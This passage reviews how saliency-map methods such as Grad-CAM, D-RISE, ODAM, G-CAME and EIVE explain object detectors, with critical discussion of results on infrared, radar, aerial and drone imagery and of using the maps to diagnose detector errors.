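Zhao and Chan also tested whether a map shows people which object the detector found. Ten participants per method looked at maps of crowd scenes and drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. They were right in 94% of 150 cases with ODAM, 61% with D-RISE and 14% with Grad-CAM. This is good evidence that ODAM can single out one object, but it doesn't show that the highlighted parts of the person are the ones the detector used.

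In crowds, ODAM maps still spread onto neighbours. Of the heat that fell on people, 57% lay inside the boxes of people other than the one being explained, though part of this is unavoidable because the boxes overlap. Odam-Train reduces the spread by training the detector to produce similar maps for proposals on the same object and different maps for different objects. This lowered the share to 51%, but the insertion score on COCO fell from 50.3 to 46.7. Zhao and Chan note a tradeoff, because a map that separates objects perfectly cannot include context. Like CAM, Odam-Train requires retraining the model.

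The maps can also help remove duplicate boxes. Ordinary non-maximum suppression may delete the box of a real object that stands partly behind another. Odam-NMS keeps a heavily overlapping box if its map correlates at 0.2 or less with the map of the more confident box. It also deletes a box with little overlap if the correlation exceeds 0.8. With this procedure and Odam-Train, FCOS found 75% of the heavily overlapping people in the CrowdHuman dataset, compared with 62% before. Processing time rose from 0.11 to 0.18 seconds per image. Vehicles in a column overlap in a similar way, but the experiment included only people.

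### Restricting the map with G-CAME

G-CAME (Gaussian Class Activation Mapping Explainer) takes a different approach. It keeps Grad-CAM's average gradient as the weight $\alpha_k$ of each feature map, uses the gradient to find the cell that produced the box, and fades out everything far from that cell. The fading comes from a Gaussian mask

$$G_\sigma(x,y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

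where $x$ and $y$ are the distances from the chosen cell and $\sigma$ sets the width. Suppose that $\sigma$ is one cell and the right truck is three cells away. Its Grad-CAM value of 0.012 shrinks by a factor of about 90, while the left truck keeps its value of 0.010. If the trucks were in adjacent cells, the right one would keep about 61% of its value.

In Faster R-CNN, the gradient covers more than one cell, so Nguyen and colleagues centre the mask on the cell with the highest gradient. They expect the relevant features to lie around it. If the class score responds most strongly to one end of a vehicle, the mask may fade out the other end.

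The published formula also treats negative weights oddly. It adds up the feature maps with positive weights and subtracts the weighted feature maps with negative ones:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\alpha_k>0} G_\sigma \odot \alpha_k A^k - \sum_{\alpha_k<0} G_\sigma \odot \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Because subtracting a negative number adds its size, the formula as written shows a pattern that lowers the class score as if it supported the class.

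Nguyen and colleagues compared G-CAME with D-RISE on COCO, using the one-stage detector YOLOX. The share of the map's heat that fell inside the labelled box was 67% for G-CAME and 18% for D-RISE. For objects covering no more than 0.5% of the image (about 45 by 45 pixels in a 640-pixel frame), the shares were 26% and 0.9%. G-CAME took 0.4 seconds per object and D-RISE took about four minutes.

The mask alone produces much of this concentration, because it suppresses distant regions whether or not the detector used them. When the researchers removed the 20% of pixels with the highest importance in each map, the detector's confidence fell by 36.8% for G-CAME and 42.3% for D-RISE. D-RISE therefore found pixels that affected the detector's confidence more, even though its maps looked noisier. If a detector recognised vehicles partly by the road they stood on, G-CAME would hide most of that evidence.

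### Objects the detector missed

Petsiuk and colleagues object that gradient methods have no output to start from when the detector misses an object. This holds for users who have only the final detections. If the detector misses a truck, a user with access to all proposals may find a weak one over it, perhaps with a "truck" score of 0.08, and differentiate that score. In a one-stage detector that scores every cell, the user can choose the cell where the truck should be and differentiate its "truck" score.

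The resulting map shows which features support the weak score, but not what a detection would have required. If the feature maps contain no response to the truck, multiplying them by a gradient can't reveal one. A Faster R-CNN detector may also discard the region before its second stage, and the region then has no final class score.

### Detectors built on transformers

DETR detectors usually begin with a convolutional backbone that produces a feature map. An encoder treats each cell of the map as a token, a list of numbers, and repeatedly mixes information between tokens through attention. A decoder then uses a fixed number of "object queries", each of which collects information from the tokens and predicts one box and class. After the encoder, the values in a cell may contain evidence from anywhere in the image, so a high Grad-CAM value there doesn't reliably show where the evidence came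 from.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by taking the gradients at the end of the backbone, before attention mixes the positions. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) did this for Grad-CAM and ODAM on five DETR detectors. They also tested their own method, EIVE, and D-RISE with 2,000 masks. The table gives pointing-game results on COCO for three of the detectors, and the time per object across all five.

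| Method | DETR | Deformable DETR | DINO | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 13% | 20% | 21% | 0.16–0.22 |
| ODAM | 60% | 75% | 82% | 0.17–0.25 |
| D-RISE | 59% | 69% | 72% | 18–56 |
| EIVE | 85% | 99.6% | 73% | 0.04–0.08 |

The one-cell example doesn't apply to an object query, which can draw on many cells. Grad-CAM still fails because it averages the gradients and so loses their positions. ODAM keeps the positions and still performs about as well as D-RISE, or better, in a small fraction of the time.

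EIVE needs no gradients. It picks the query whose prediction best matches the target box and class, then uses that query's cross-attention weights, which show how much the query took from each position. It combines the weights from all six decoder layers in a way that favours positions with high weights in every layer. EIVE had the best insertion scores for most of the detectors, but its deletion scores were about the same as D-RISE's for Deformable DETR and DINO.

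Attention weights show where a query collected information, but later steps may not use all of it. Zhao and Chan raised this objection after comparing DETR's attention with ODAM maps. For a remote control lying on a bed, the encoder's attention covered the surroundings, while ODAM indicated that the class score depended much less on them. The decoder's attention marked all the outer parts of a zebra without showing which part determined which edge of the box. EIVE also produces a single map per object, so it can't separate the class from the individual coordinates.

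The way it combines layers also makes the maps look more precise. With Deformable DETR on COCO, replacing a simple average over the layers with the full procedure raised the share of heat inside the labelled box from 75% to 92%, but the pointing-game result hardly changed. Xiang and colleagues reported no deletion or insertion scores here, so the comparison doesn't show that the sharper maps are more faithful.

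Some detectors also use a transformer as the backbone, which leaves no convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the usual adaptation, which treats image-patch tokens as cells of a feature map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published adaptations, found that papers often fail to specify which internal values they used or how they handled the tokens. Some multiply gradients directly by attention weights and call the result Grad-CAM, even though they skip the averaging step. Two maps labelled Grad-CAM may therefore come from different calculations.

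*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested backbones without a detector. Several ended in a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and enlarging it 32 times produced square blocks in the map. An analyst could mistake the edge of a block for the edge of a vehicle. Grad-CAM++ was about as stable as Grad-CAM when attention was local, but became unstable when every patch could exchange information with all the others. An example map for one such backbone was nearly empty.

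### When the supplier keeps the weights

Grad-CAM, its variants for detectors and EIVE are all white-box methods, so users cannot run them if a supplier delivers a sealed program or an online service that returns only boxes and scores. This rules out ODAM, even though it produces a map within milliseconds, which might be useful to an operator.

The supplier could compute the maps and deliver them with the detections. The user would then have to trust the supplier's choice of score, layer and smoothing, all of which can change the map. The user could also train a similar detector and explain that one, but its maps may not apply to the detector in service. D-RISE can examine the detector in service without access to its internals, though much more slowly than Grad-CAM.

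## Results on infrared, radar and aerial images

Most of the evidence on RISE and Grad-CAM for infrared, radar and aerial images comes from civilian scenes. *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data* (Bayer, Münch and Arens, 2021) used infrared and visible driving scenes. *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery* (Ben Hassine, 2026) explained a detector of cars and trucks in aerial photographs, and *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hogan, 2025) used drone images of Chinese cities. *C-RISE* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used radar images of military vehicles, but its model only classified vehicles that were already centred in the image.

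Ben Hassine's work is a master's thesis, Hogan's is a doctoral thesis, and C-RISE is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. None of the results below come from tests with military operators.

### Visible light and three infrared bands

Bayer and colleagues at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, used a public dataset of driving scenes recorded around a university by day and night. Four cameras recorded the scenes, one in visible light and the others in near-, mid- and far-infrared. Near-infrared images mostly show reflected light, as ordinary photographs do, while mid- and far-infrared images mainly show heat.

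For each band, the researchers trained a separate EfficientDet-D0, a small one-stage detector, on images resized to 512 by 512 pixels. They used Grad-CAM, RISE and SIDU to explain the highest-scoring detection in each test image. SIDU (Similarity Difference and Uniqueness) uses the network's own feature maps as masks. It gives more weight to masks that produce an output close to the original but different from those of the other masks. It cannot target a particular class.

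To find the target again after masking, Bayer and colleagues kept only boxes with a score of at least 0.05 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the original box, then chose the one with the highest IoU. This rule excludes most neighbouring objects. But the maps depend mainly on the chosen box's score, which may not fall when the box shifts slightly, so they explain the class more than the position.

| Images used for training | Deletion: Grad-CAM | Deletion: RISE | Deletion: SIDU | Insertion: Grad-CAM | Insertion: RISE | Insertion: SIDU |
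|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Near-infrared | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Mid-infrared | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Far-infrared | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Visible and mid-infrared | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

RISE and SIDU had much better deletion scores than Grad-CAM in every band. Among the single bands, the gap was widest in far-infrared, where RISE scored 0.17 and Grad-CAM scored 0.53. Grad-CAM's insertion score in that band was 0.52, almost the same as its deletion score. A useful ranking of the pixels should give a much higher insertion score than deletion score, so Grad-CAM's ranking apparently carried little information.

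Comparing bands is harder because the areas under the deletion and insertion curves depend on the detector's initial confidence. If a detection starts at a confidence of 0.8 instead of 0.4 and the curves keep their shape, both areas double. The higher values in the heat bands may therefore only mean that the detector was more confident. Dividing insertion by deletion roughly removes this effect. From visible light to far-infrared, the ratio rises from 2.6 to 3.6 for RISE and falls from 1.4 to 1.0 for Grad-CAM. Camera resolution doesn't explain these changes, because the visible and far-infrared cameras both recorded 640 by 480 pixels.

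Bayer and colleagues also trained one network on visible and mid-infrared images together and found that its maps were more focused. The scores don't show that the maps were more faithful. The combined network's ratio for RISE was 2.6, compared with 3.6 for the network trained on mid-infrared alone.

### Why Grad-CAM did so badly

Part of the answer may lie in how the researchers implemented Grad-CAM. Their published formula sets negative values to zero before adding up the weighted feature maps, not afterwards:

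$$S = \sum_k \text{ReLU}(\alpha_k A^k)$$

If one feature map contributes +3 to a cell and another contributes −5, the standard formula gives 0 and this one gives 3. Its saliency map can therefore highlight a cell whose total evidence counts against the class.

Many of the maps were also empty or nearly empty, which Bayer and colleagues attribute to the ReLU. Most of the weighted values were probably negative, since the maps showed several spots when the researchers left out the ReLU. Applying the ReLU before summing, rather than after as in the standard formula, can't have emptied the maps. A sum of positive parts is never smaller than the positive part of the sum, so the standard formula would have left at least as many cells empty.

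An empty map gives no order in which to remove pixels, so its deletion score is arbitrary. This could explain why Grad-CAM's far-infrared deletion scores had a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.07 for RISE. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against Grad-CAM on infrared images in general. It also did not include methods such as ODAM that keep the gradients local.

The number of masks used for the RISE results is also unclear. The description of the experiment specifies 500 masks, an 8 by 8 grid and a 10% chance of keeping each cell, but the reported running time is for 5,000 masks. With 500 masks, each cell is visible about 50 times, and that count typically varies by about 7, or 13%, by chance. With 5,000 masks, the variation falls to about 4%. If the scores come from 500 masks, RISE might have done better with more.

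Grad-CAM took 0.1 seconds to produce a saliency map, SIDU 8.5 seconds and RISE 32 seconds. Bayer and colleagues conclude that only Grad-CAM is fast enough for real-time use, although it had the worst scores. They found RISE's maps the clearest. SIDU had the best scores overall, but its maps were diffuse and seemed to highlight random areas too.

### What a hidden pixel looks like to each sensor

RISE relies on masking to remove information from a region. In infrared and radar images, the mask may instead look like a real feature of the scene. Most thermal displays show warm surfaces as bright, so a black mask looks like a very cold surface.

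Suppose the ground in a thermal image has a brightness of 90 and a truck's engine 220, on a scale from 0 to 255. Setting the engine to 0 changes it from 130 brighter than the ground to 90 darker. If the detector has learned that parked trucks look colder than warm asphalt, the black patch may count as evidence for a truck. A fill of 100 would nearly disappear against the ground.

RISE's usual fill, the average of the training images, is safer than black in this example. But a training set recorded in both summer and winter may have an average that matches neither season. Blurring avoids choosing a single value, but a blurred hot engine is still a warm patch that the detector may use.

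Smooth roads and calm water look dark in a radar image, and so does the radar shadow, the strip of ground behind a vehicle that the pulses cannot reach. The shadow's outline depends on the vehicle's height and shape. A black mask beside a tank can therefore make its shadow appear longer, and the saliency map will then reflect how the detector responds to a tank that looks different. Radar images also have a grain called speckle, which is stronger on brighter surfaces. A blurred patch has no speckle, so it doesn't look like natural ground either.

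Tests by Zhu and colleagues show how much the choice of fill for replaced pixels matters. They kept only the pixels whose saliency was above 25% of the highest possible value, replaced the rest, and measured the share of the class score lost. They then replaced the highlighted pixels and kept the others. In each test they used strong multiplicative noise, which imitates speckle, as the first fill and a strong blur as the second.

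| Test | Replacement | Score lost with Grad-CAM map | Score lost with RISE map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep highlighted pixels (lower is better) | noise | 70% | 74% |
| Keep highlighted pixels (lower is better) | blur | 7% | 1% |
| Replace highlighted pixels (higher is better) | noise | 70% | 44% |
| Replace highlighted pixels (higher is better) | blur | 28% | 39% |

With the same RISE maps, the classifier lost 74% of its score when noise replaced the background and 1% when blur did. The fill also changed which method won. Replacing the highlighted pixels with noise favoured Grad-CAM, while replacing them with blur favoured RISE. (The caption for the last row mentions noise, apparently by mistake, since the results belong to the blur experiment.)

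The two methods may also have highlighted areas of different size, because a fixed threshold keeps more pixels from a diffuse map than from a concentrated one. This makes the comparison between methods less reliable, but it does not affect the comparison between noise and blur for a single method, because that comparison uses the same pixels.

### Grouping the masks for radar images

C-RISE changes RISE in two ways to suit radar images. First, it blurs hidden areas instead of setting them to zero:

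$$X'_i = X \odot M_i + G(X) \odot (1-M_i)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $M_i$ a mask and $G(X)$ a blurred copy of the image. Second, C-RISE sorts the masks into groups before combining them. The classifier returns a probability for each of ten vehicle types, and k-means clustering groups masks with similar sets of probabilities.

Within each group, C-RISE sums the masks, weighting each by the score for the predicted class, as RISE does. It then masks the image with the group's map, runs the classifier once more and weights the group by how much the new score exceeds the score of a black image. The final map is the weighted sum of the group maps.

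Suppose a classifier mistakes a T-62 tank for a BTR-60 personnel carrier when its turret is hidden. The masks that hide the turret would tend to fall into one group and those that show it into another. If the second group's map preserves more of the "T-62" score, it gets a higher weight, and the turret becomes more salient in the final map. If all groups had the same weight, C-RISE would give the same map as RISE with blurring. To test each group, C-RISE multiplies the image by the group's map without adding blur, so this step darkens pixels again.

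Zhu and colleagues used 5,172 MSTAR images of 100 by 100 pixels, 2,636 of them for testing. Their classifier, a version of AlexNet, identified 97.6% of the vehicles correctly. C-RISE used 2,000 masks, an 8 by 8 grid and four groups. The results were sensitive to the number of groups, and four or eight worked best. Zhu and colleagues compared C-RISE with other methods, including Score-CAM, which uses each feature map as a mask and weights it by the resulting class score.

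| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of heat inside the vehicle's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.277 | 0.132 | 48% |
| Score-CAM | 0.551 | 0.025 | 50% |
| RISE | 0.466 | 0.042 | 37% |
| C-RISE | 0.688 | 0.132 | 51% |

C-RISE improved the insertion score of RISE from 0.466 to 0.688, but its deletion score was about three times as high, which is worse. The fill used for hidden pixels could explain both results. RISE's original tests use blur for insertion and a constant value for deletion. If Zhu and colleagues kept those settings, each method did better on the test that used its own kind of fill, which is blur for C-RISE and a constant value for RISE. They did not test blurring and grouping separately, so grouping may have contributed little to the gain in insertion.

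They also count it as a success that C-RISE put more heat on the vehicle than RISE did. The share of RISE's heat on the vehicle varied widely, from 9% for one type of personnel carrier to 64% for a bulldozer, while C-RISE's stayed between 44% and 59%. But Shaya found that a network can identify most MSTAR vehicles from the surrounding ground alone. If this classifier also relied on the ground, a map with 9% of its heat on the vehicle could be the more faithful one. Running C-RISE on a classifier shown to rely on the ground would show whether its maps reveal that reliance.

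### Vehicles smaller than a grid cell

MSTAR vehicles fill a large part of each image, but vehicles in drone and aerial images are often too small for the explanation method to show any detail. For example, a 20-by-20-pixel vehicle in a 640-pixel image has a quarter of the area of a 40-pixel cell in D-RISE's usual mask grid, and about 40% of the area of a 32-pixel cell in a deep feature map.

Blending between mask cells spreads the heat further. Even if the score depended on a single pixel and rose in proportion to that pixel's visibility, the hot spot in a D-RISE map would be about 58 pixels wide at half its peak height. A map this blurred can't distinguish a roof from a bonnet, and it may not distinguish a vehicle from its shadow or from the car parked next to it.

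A 128 by 128 grid would have 5-pixel cells, but with 16,384 cells instead of 256, D-RISE would need far more masks to get a stable map. Masking only a 160-pixel window around the vehicle would take less computation, and a 16 by 16 grid over that window has 10-pixel cells. But the map then can't show whether the detector relied on a road or building outside the window.

Gradient methods can use finer feature maps. YOLOv11, for example, also predicts from a grid of 80 by 80 cells, each covering 8 by 8 pixels of a 640-pixel image. The 20-pixel vehicle spans two or three cells in each direction on this grid. However, each detection's score still depends on only one cell of the last layer, so HiResCAM marks just a small spot at that layer.

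Deletion scores become less informative too. The vehicle covers 400 of 409,600 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. If the test removes 1% of the pixels at a time, the first step removes the whole vehicle for every map that ranks its pixels highest. Maps that rank the roof and bonnet differently can then get the same score.

### A master's thesis on aerial photographs

Ben Hassine compared explanation methods on EAGLE, a set of aerial photographs from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which also hosted the project. EAGLE has 215,986 labelled vehicles in 748 images of 5,616 by 3,744 pixels. Each pixel covers between 5 and 45 centimetres of ground, so a 4.5-metre car may be 10 to 90 pixels long.

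Ben Hassine cut the photographs into patches of 640 by 640 pixels and trained YOLOv11l to find small and large vehicles. The detector reached an average precision of 78% at the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5 and about 45% on the stricter measure, which averages over several thresholds. Cutting up the images preserves small vehicles but increases the computation needed to explain the detections. With a 10% overlap, one photograph needs about 70 patches, so D-RISE with 5,000 masks per patch would take about 350,000 detector runs.

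The thesis tested D-RISE, D-CLOSE and SODEx as black-box methods. SODEx (Surrogate Object Detector Explainer) applies LIME to a detector, using the confidence of the box that best overlaps the target as the score. Its maps were coarser than those of the other two methods. Grad-CAM's maps were noisy, and HiResCAM's showed each vehicle as a small blob near the centre of its box.

Ben Hassine's own method, Receptive-Field-Based HiResCAM, tries to show which pixels lie behind that blob:

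1. It computes a HiResCAM map in the detector's last feature maps, which usually leaves between one and five cells with nonzero values.
2. For each of these cells, it calculates how strongly every pixel of the input image affects the cell's values, and smooths the result.
3. It multiplies this pixel map by the cell's HiResCAM value and adds up the maps of all the cells.
4. It repeats the procedure for every proposal whose IoU with the target box exceeds 0.45 and averages the maps, weighted by confidence.

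Unlike an enlarged heatmap, this method takes account of pixels outside a cell's own square. But the second step measures only the strength of a pixel's effect on the cell, not its sign, so pixels that weaken the detection can appear to support it. The second step is also the same whichever output is being explained, so if a single cell is active, the maps for a box's confidence, width and height all have the same shape. This undermines the claim that the method can explain each of these outputs separately.

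The thesis reports insertion and deletion scores for three example images. The table shows insertion minus deletion, where higher is better.

| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.066 |
| HiResCAM | −0.174 | 0.362 | 0.040 |
| Receptive-Field-Based HiResCAM | 0.869 | 0.857 | 0.589 |
| D-RISE | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.393 |
| D-CLOSE | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.595 |

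(For the second image, the thesis lists 0.362 as Grad-CAM's difference, but its own insertion and deletion scores give 0.519. The values in that row appear to have moved by one column.)

Ben Hassine concludes that the new method is as faithful as black-box methods and about ten times faster, but three images are too few to establish this. On the first two images, D-RISE, D-CLOSE and the new method all had deletion scores of 0.01 or less, as expected if removing the first few pixels erased a small vehicle, so the differences between their scores on those images are nearly meaningless. The large gap between these methods and ordinary Grad-CAM is more credible, because it fits both the arithmetic for small objects and the COCO results for detectors.

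The D-RISE maps also suggested that the detector often relied most on vehicle roofs, windows and shadows. Some false detections came from white surfaces with shadows that resembled white trucks. In maps of missed cars, nearby buildings had values below the background, which suggested that the buildings had lowered the score.

Ben Hassine checked this by painting one such building black. The detector then found the car with a confidence of 0.51, well above its threshold of 0.25. In another test, painting over the long rear part of a truck produced a smaller box with a much higher confidence. The thesis suggests that the training data contained too few cars beside buildings and too few long trucks.

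Both tests show that the painted region affected the output, but the black paint makes the reason uncertain. A black area in an aerial photograph looks like a shadow, and the same maps had highlighted shadows as evidence for vehicles. The detector might have found the car because the building was gone or because a large dark patch had appeared beside it. Filling the region with road texture instead would help distinguish these explanations.

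### A doctoral thesis on drone images

Hogan applied Grad-CAM to YOLOv5 on VisDrone, a set of 10,209 drone images from Chinese cities. Most of the labelled boxes are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, and the objects are often close together or partly hidden.

The version for drone images explains a class rather than a single vehicle. It discards boxes with low objectness, backpropagates the remaining scores for a class such as "car" together, and makes a separate map for each of YOLOv5's three detection layers. In one example, the first layer detected the distant cars, while the last detected only one car in the top third of the image. A user who looked only at the last layer, as is usually advised for classifiers, would learn little about the small vehicles.

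Hogan also made maps for the objectness score. In one image, the detector missed several trucks near the top and bottom edges, and the objectness map suggested that the detector had treated them as background. A later version keeps only the proposals that overlap a chosen box, which gives one map per object. Hogan developed that version on street-level driving scenes, so the results don't show whether Grad-CAM can separate neighbouring vehicles seen from a drone.

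The running times show a conflict between finding small objects and explaining them quickly. YOLOv5 processed about 39 images per second alone and about 5 with Grad-CAM. To find more small objects, Hogan cut each image into overlapping tiles of 512 pixels and also passed a reduced copy of the whole image to the detector. This increased correct detections of objects under 24 pixels across by 179% but lowered the speed to about 18 images per second. The Grad-CAM timing doesn't include tiles. One example image needed six tiles and the reduced copy, so if the time grows in proportion to the number of inputs, YOLOv5 with Grad-CAM would process less than one such image per second.

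Two tests examined whether the maps depend on the detector. In the first, Hogan replaced the network's weights with random values, one layer after another, and the maps for "car" changed visibly. Randomizing layers that come after a detection layer had little effect on that layer's map, as expected, because the later layers don't contribute to its output.

In the second, Hogan added noise to the images, strongest where the map's values were highest. About 38% of the original boxes no longer had a match with an IoU of at least 0.5. Among the rest, confidence fell by 78% on average. The noise clearly hit pixels that mattered, but noise almost anywhere on a 20-pixel car could stop a detector from finding it. Judging how well the map identified those pixels would require comparing these figures with the effect of the same amount of noise placed at random.

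### Detectors that combine infrared and visible images

Many systems use infrared and visible cameras together because the two fail under different conditions. *RGBT Salient Object Detection* (2020) notes that thermal images become unreliable at thermal crossover, when an object and its background reach a similar temperature, while visible images are unaffected. A combined detector extracts features from both images and merges them. *Multispectral Detection Transformer with Infrared-Centric Feature Fusion* (2025), for example, prioritizes infrared features and uses the visible ones for context.

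Bayer and colleagues trained their joint network on both kinds of images but gave it only one image at a time, so its maps don't show how much a detector relies on one camera relative to the other.

A Grad-CAM map computed after the detector merges the features from two cameras can show where the evidence lies but not which camera supplied it. According to *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026), later parts of the detector can likewise estimate only indirectly whether the merged features are reliable, even though blur, low light or poor alignment may have spoiled one of the images. A user could compute Grad-CAM separately for each camera, before the features are merged. The two maps would need a common colour scale, or a camera with almost no influence could look as important as the other.

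RISE can also produce a separate map for each camera, but the result depends on how one applies the masks. Suppose a detector gives a truck a score of 0.9 if it is visible in either image and 0.1 if it is hidden in both. Masking only the infrared image never changes the score, so infrared appears irrelevant. Applying the same mask to both images lowers the score by 0.8 when the truck is hidden, but doesn't separate the cameras' contributions. With independent masks that each show the truck half the time, the average score is 0.9 when the truck is visible in infrared and 0.5 when it is hidden there. This difference of 0.4 appears in both cameras' maps and correctly shows that the detector can use either one.

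Using independent masks still requires knowing which pixels in the two images show the same object. The cameras in the driving scenes had different viewpoints, so the dataset also includes images converted to a common viewpoint. On a drone, a small error in this conversion could matter a great deal, since a 20-pixel shift would move a 20-pixel vehicle completely off its counterpart in the other image.

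## Using the maps to find a detector's errors

In the tests on aerial photographs, Ben Hassine suspected from the maps that buildings were causing the detector to miss cars, then painted over a building to check. Developers can investigate other errors in the same way. They compare the maps that suit the error, guess at a cause, and change the image or the training data to test the guess.

| Error | Maps to compare | What the comparison can show |
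|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The missed object's labelled box; similar objects the detector found | Whether any part of the object still counts as evidence |
| Badly placed box | The predicted box; the labelled box | Which region stretched or shrank the box |
| Wrong class | The predicted class and the true class, for the same box | Which region favours the wrong class |
| False detection on background | The false detection; correct detections of that class | What the background has in common with real objects |
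| Reliance on background | Averages over many correct detections | Whether importance regularly falls outside the box |

### A backpack, an umbrella and a television

D-RISE can explain a box that a person draws around a missed object. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack in an everyday photograph, and the map highlighted the straps. They conclude that the detector still used the straps as evidence for a backpack, so the failure probably happened later, for example when non-maximum suppression deleted the box. If a map highlights nothing relevant, the detector may never have learned the necessary features.

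The colours alone don't justify this conclusion, because the straps could appear red even if no proposal matched the backpack well. The list of proposals is more direct evidence. If it contains a backpack box with a confidence of 0.7 that overlaps a higher-confidence box, non-maximum suppression probably caused the error. If the best backpack box has a confidence of only 0.15, more training examples would probably help more than a different suppression rule.

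In another photograph, the detector found an umbrella but made the box too large. Petsiuk and colleagues computed maps for the predicted and labelled boxes, then subtracted one from the other. The difference highlighted the umbrella's handle, which they identify as the cause of the oversized box.

They used the same subtraction for a television that the detector had labelled as a microwave. The two targets have the same box and differ only in class. Suppose the same proposal, with class probabilities $P$ and objectness $O$, is the best match for both. For one mask, the difference between the weights is then

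$$w_{\text{microwave}} - w_{\text{TV}} = \text{IoU} \cdot O \cdot \frac{P_{\text{microwave}} - P_{\text{TV}}}{\|P\|}$$

The difference map mainly highlights regions that raise the "microwave" score above the "television" score. It can also highlight regions that help the detector find an object of any class there, because the result is multiplied by the IoU and the objectness.

A user should centre the two maps, by subtracting each map's own average, before subtracting one from the other. In a D-RISE map, pixels with no effect get the average weight of all masks. If that average is 0.5 for the predicted class and 0.3 for the true one, then without centring the maps differ by 0.2 even over an empty wall.

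The television example also shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of an error. Petsiuk and colleagues blame the surroundings in their text, but in their figure caption they say the detector confused the television's panel with a microwave's. The first explanation would call for more training pictures of televisions in kitchens, and the second for more pictures of televisions with visible controls. Running the detector once with the panel covered and once with the surroundings covered would help to decide between them.

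### Markers planted in the training images

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a detector's error, so they can't easily check whether a map shows it. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore created an error deliberately. They placed a round marker on a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the COCO images and trained YOLOv3 on these images. On images without markers, average precision fell by 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs, while other classes were unaffected. These are relative drops, so a score of 70% would fall to about 62% for hydrants and 61% for stop signs.

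The researchers then moved the marker. When they placed it well away from a hydrant, the detector reported a second hydrant on empty background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the marker. When they placed it inside a hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower. In one image, the detector also labelled the real hydrant as a bottle. Petsiuk and colleagues give two explanations for this error too. In the text, they attribute it to the top of the hydrant, which looks like a bottle top, but in the caption they attribute it to the marker.

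Moving the marker changed the detector's output, which shows that the detector used it, and the maps also highlighted it. However, the researchers knew what to look for and showed selected examples. They don't report how often the maps highlighted the marker, or whether someone who didn't know about it would have noticed. The marker was also a compact coloured dot that looked the same in every image. A detector trained on military images might instead rely on the soil of one training ground, which fills the whole frame, and the resulting map could look like noise.

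### Averaging maps over a class

One map is weak evidence of how a detector generally behaves. It covers a single image, it contains sampling noise if it comes from random masks, and people can usually think of a reason for whatever it highlights. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore also averaged maps over all detections of a class. They first cropped each map to the detected box and some of its surroundings, rescaled its values and resized it to the average size for the class.

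For "person", the average map was brightest on the upper body. For "sink", it was bright above the box. The researchers then realised that COCO's labellers hadn't counted the tap as part of the sink, but the detector had learned to use it anyway. Relying on something outside the object is harmless in this case. In the marker experiment, the average map for hydrants had a bright spot in the top-left corner. A developer who saw it could have suspected that the detector relied on the marker before running any test with moved markers.

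Averaging 100 maps reduces independent random noise by a factor of ten. It does not reduce errors that a method repeats in every image, such as Grad-CAM's tendency to highlight neighbouring objects of the same class. An average can also hide a flaw in the detector that affects few images. If a detector relied on a watermark in 5% of its detections, the watermark would barely show in the average. Petsiuk and colleagues cite Lapuschkin and colleagues, who sorted a classifier's maps into clusters and found a cluster in which the classifier relied on a watermark. The same approach revealed nothing suspicious in COCO, though it separated maps that were mirror images of each other.

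Averaging maps over detections also leaves out every object the detector missed. To explain errors, a tester should average the maps of missed objects and false detections separately and compare each average with the one for correct detections.

Vehicles seen from above can also point in any direction, so a plain average of their maps would mix truck cabs with cargo beds. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020) avoided this by centring each military vehicle in their radar images and rotating it to face right. They then hid the same 11-by-11-pixel square in all images of a group and recorded the share that their network, a version of AlexNet, still classified correctly. Moving the square 5 pixels at a time produced one map for the whole group.

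The most important areas varied with the type of vehicle and its orientation, but the top of the vehicle and the parts facing the radar were important especially often. Rotating the images rotates the radar shadows too, so a map for one type of vehicle mixes shadows from all sides. Belloni and colleagues also made maps for five ranges of orientation, which reduces this mixing.

### Radar classifiers that rely on the ground

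The best-documented case of a military recognition model using the background comes from radar, where researchers call echoes from the surrounding ground "clutter". The models are classifiers, so the findings don't transfer directly to detectors.

As Shaya reports, Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM in 2018 to a network that identified 97.6% of MSTAR vehicles correctly, and found that the network relied on clutter for 6 of the 10 classes. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) concludes that clutter plays no role in another network trained on MSTAR. The two networks may have differed, but Grad-CAM can also mark the wrong places in some architectures, so the heatmaps alone can't show which explanation is right.

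Hiding whole regions gives a more direct test. Shaya reports that Belloni and colleagues found their classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the clutter and to 27% when they removed the vehicle. This suggests that the classifier relies on clutter almost as much as on the vehicle. However, the network had never seen images with large black areas, so these may have caused some of the drop.

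Shaya avoided this problem by training new networks on the masked images. With the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image set to zero, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, the network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. A network given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings reached 98.5%. The experiment doesn't show how much a network trained on complete images uses the ground.

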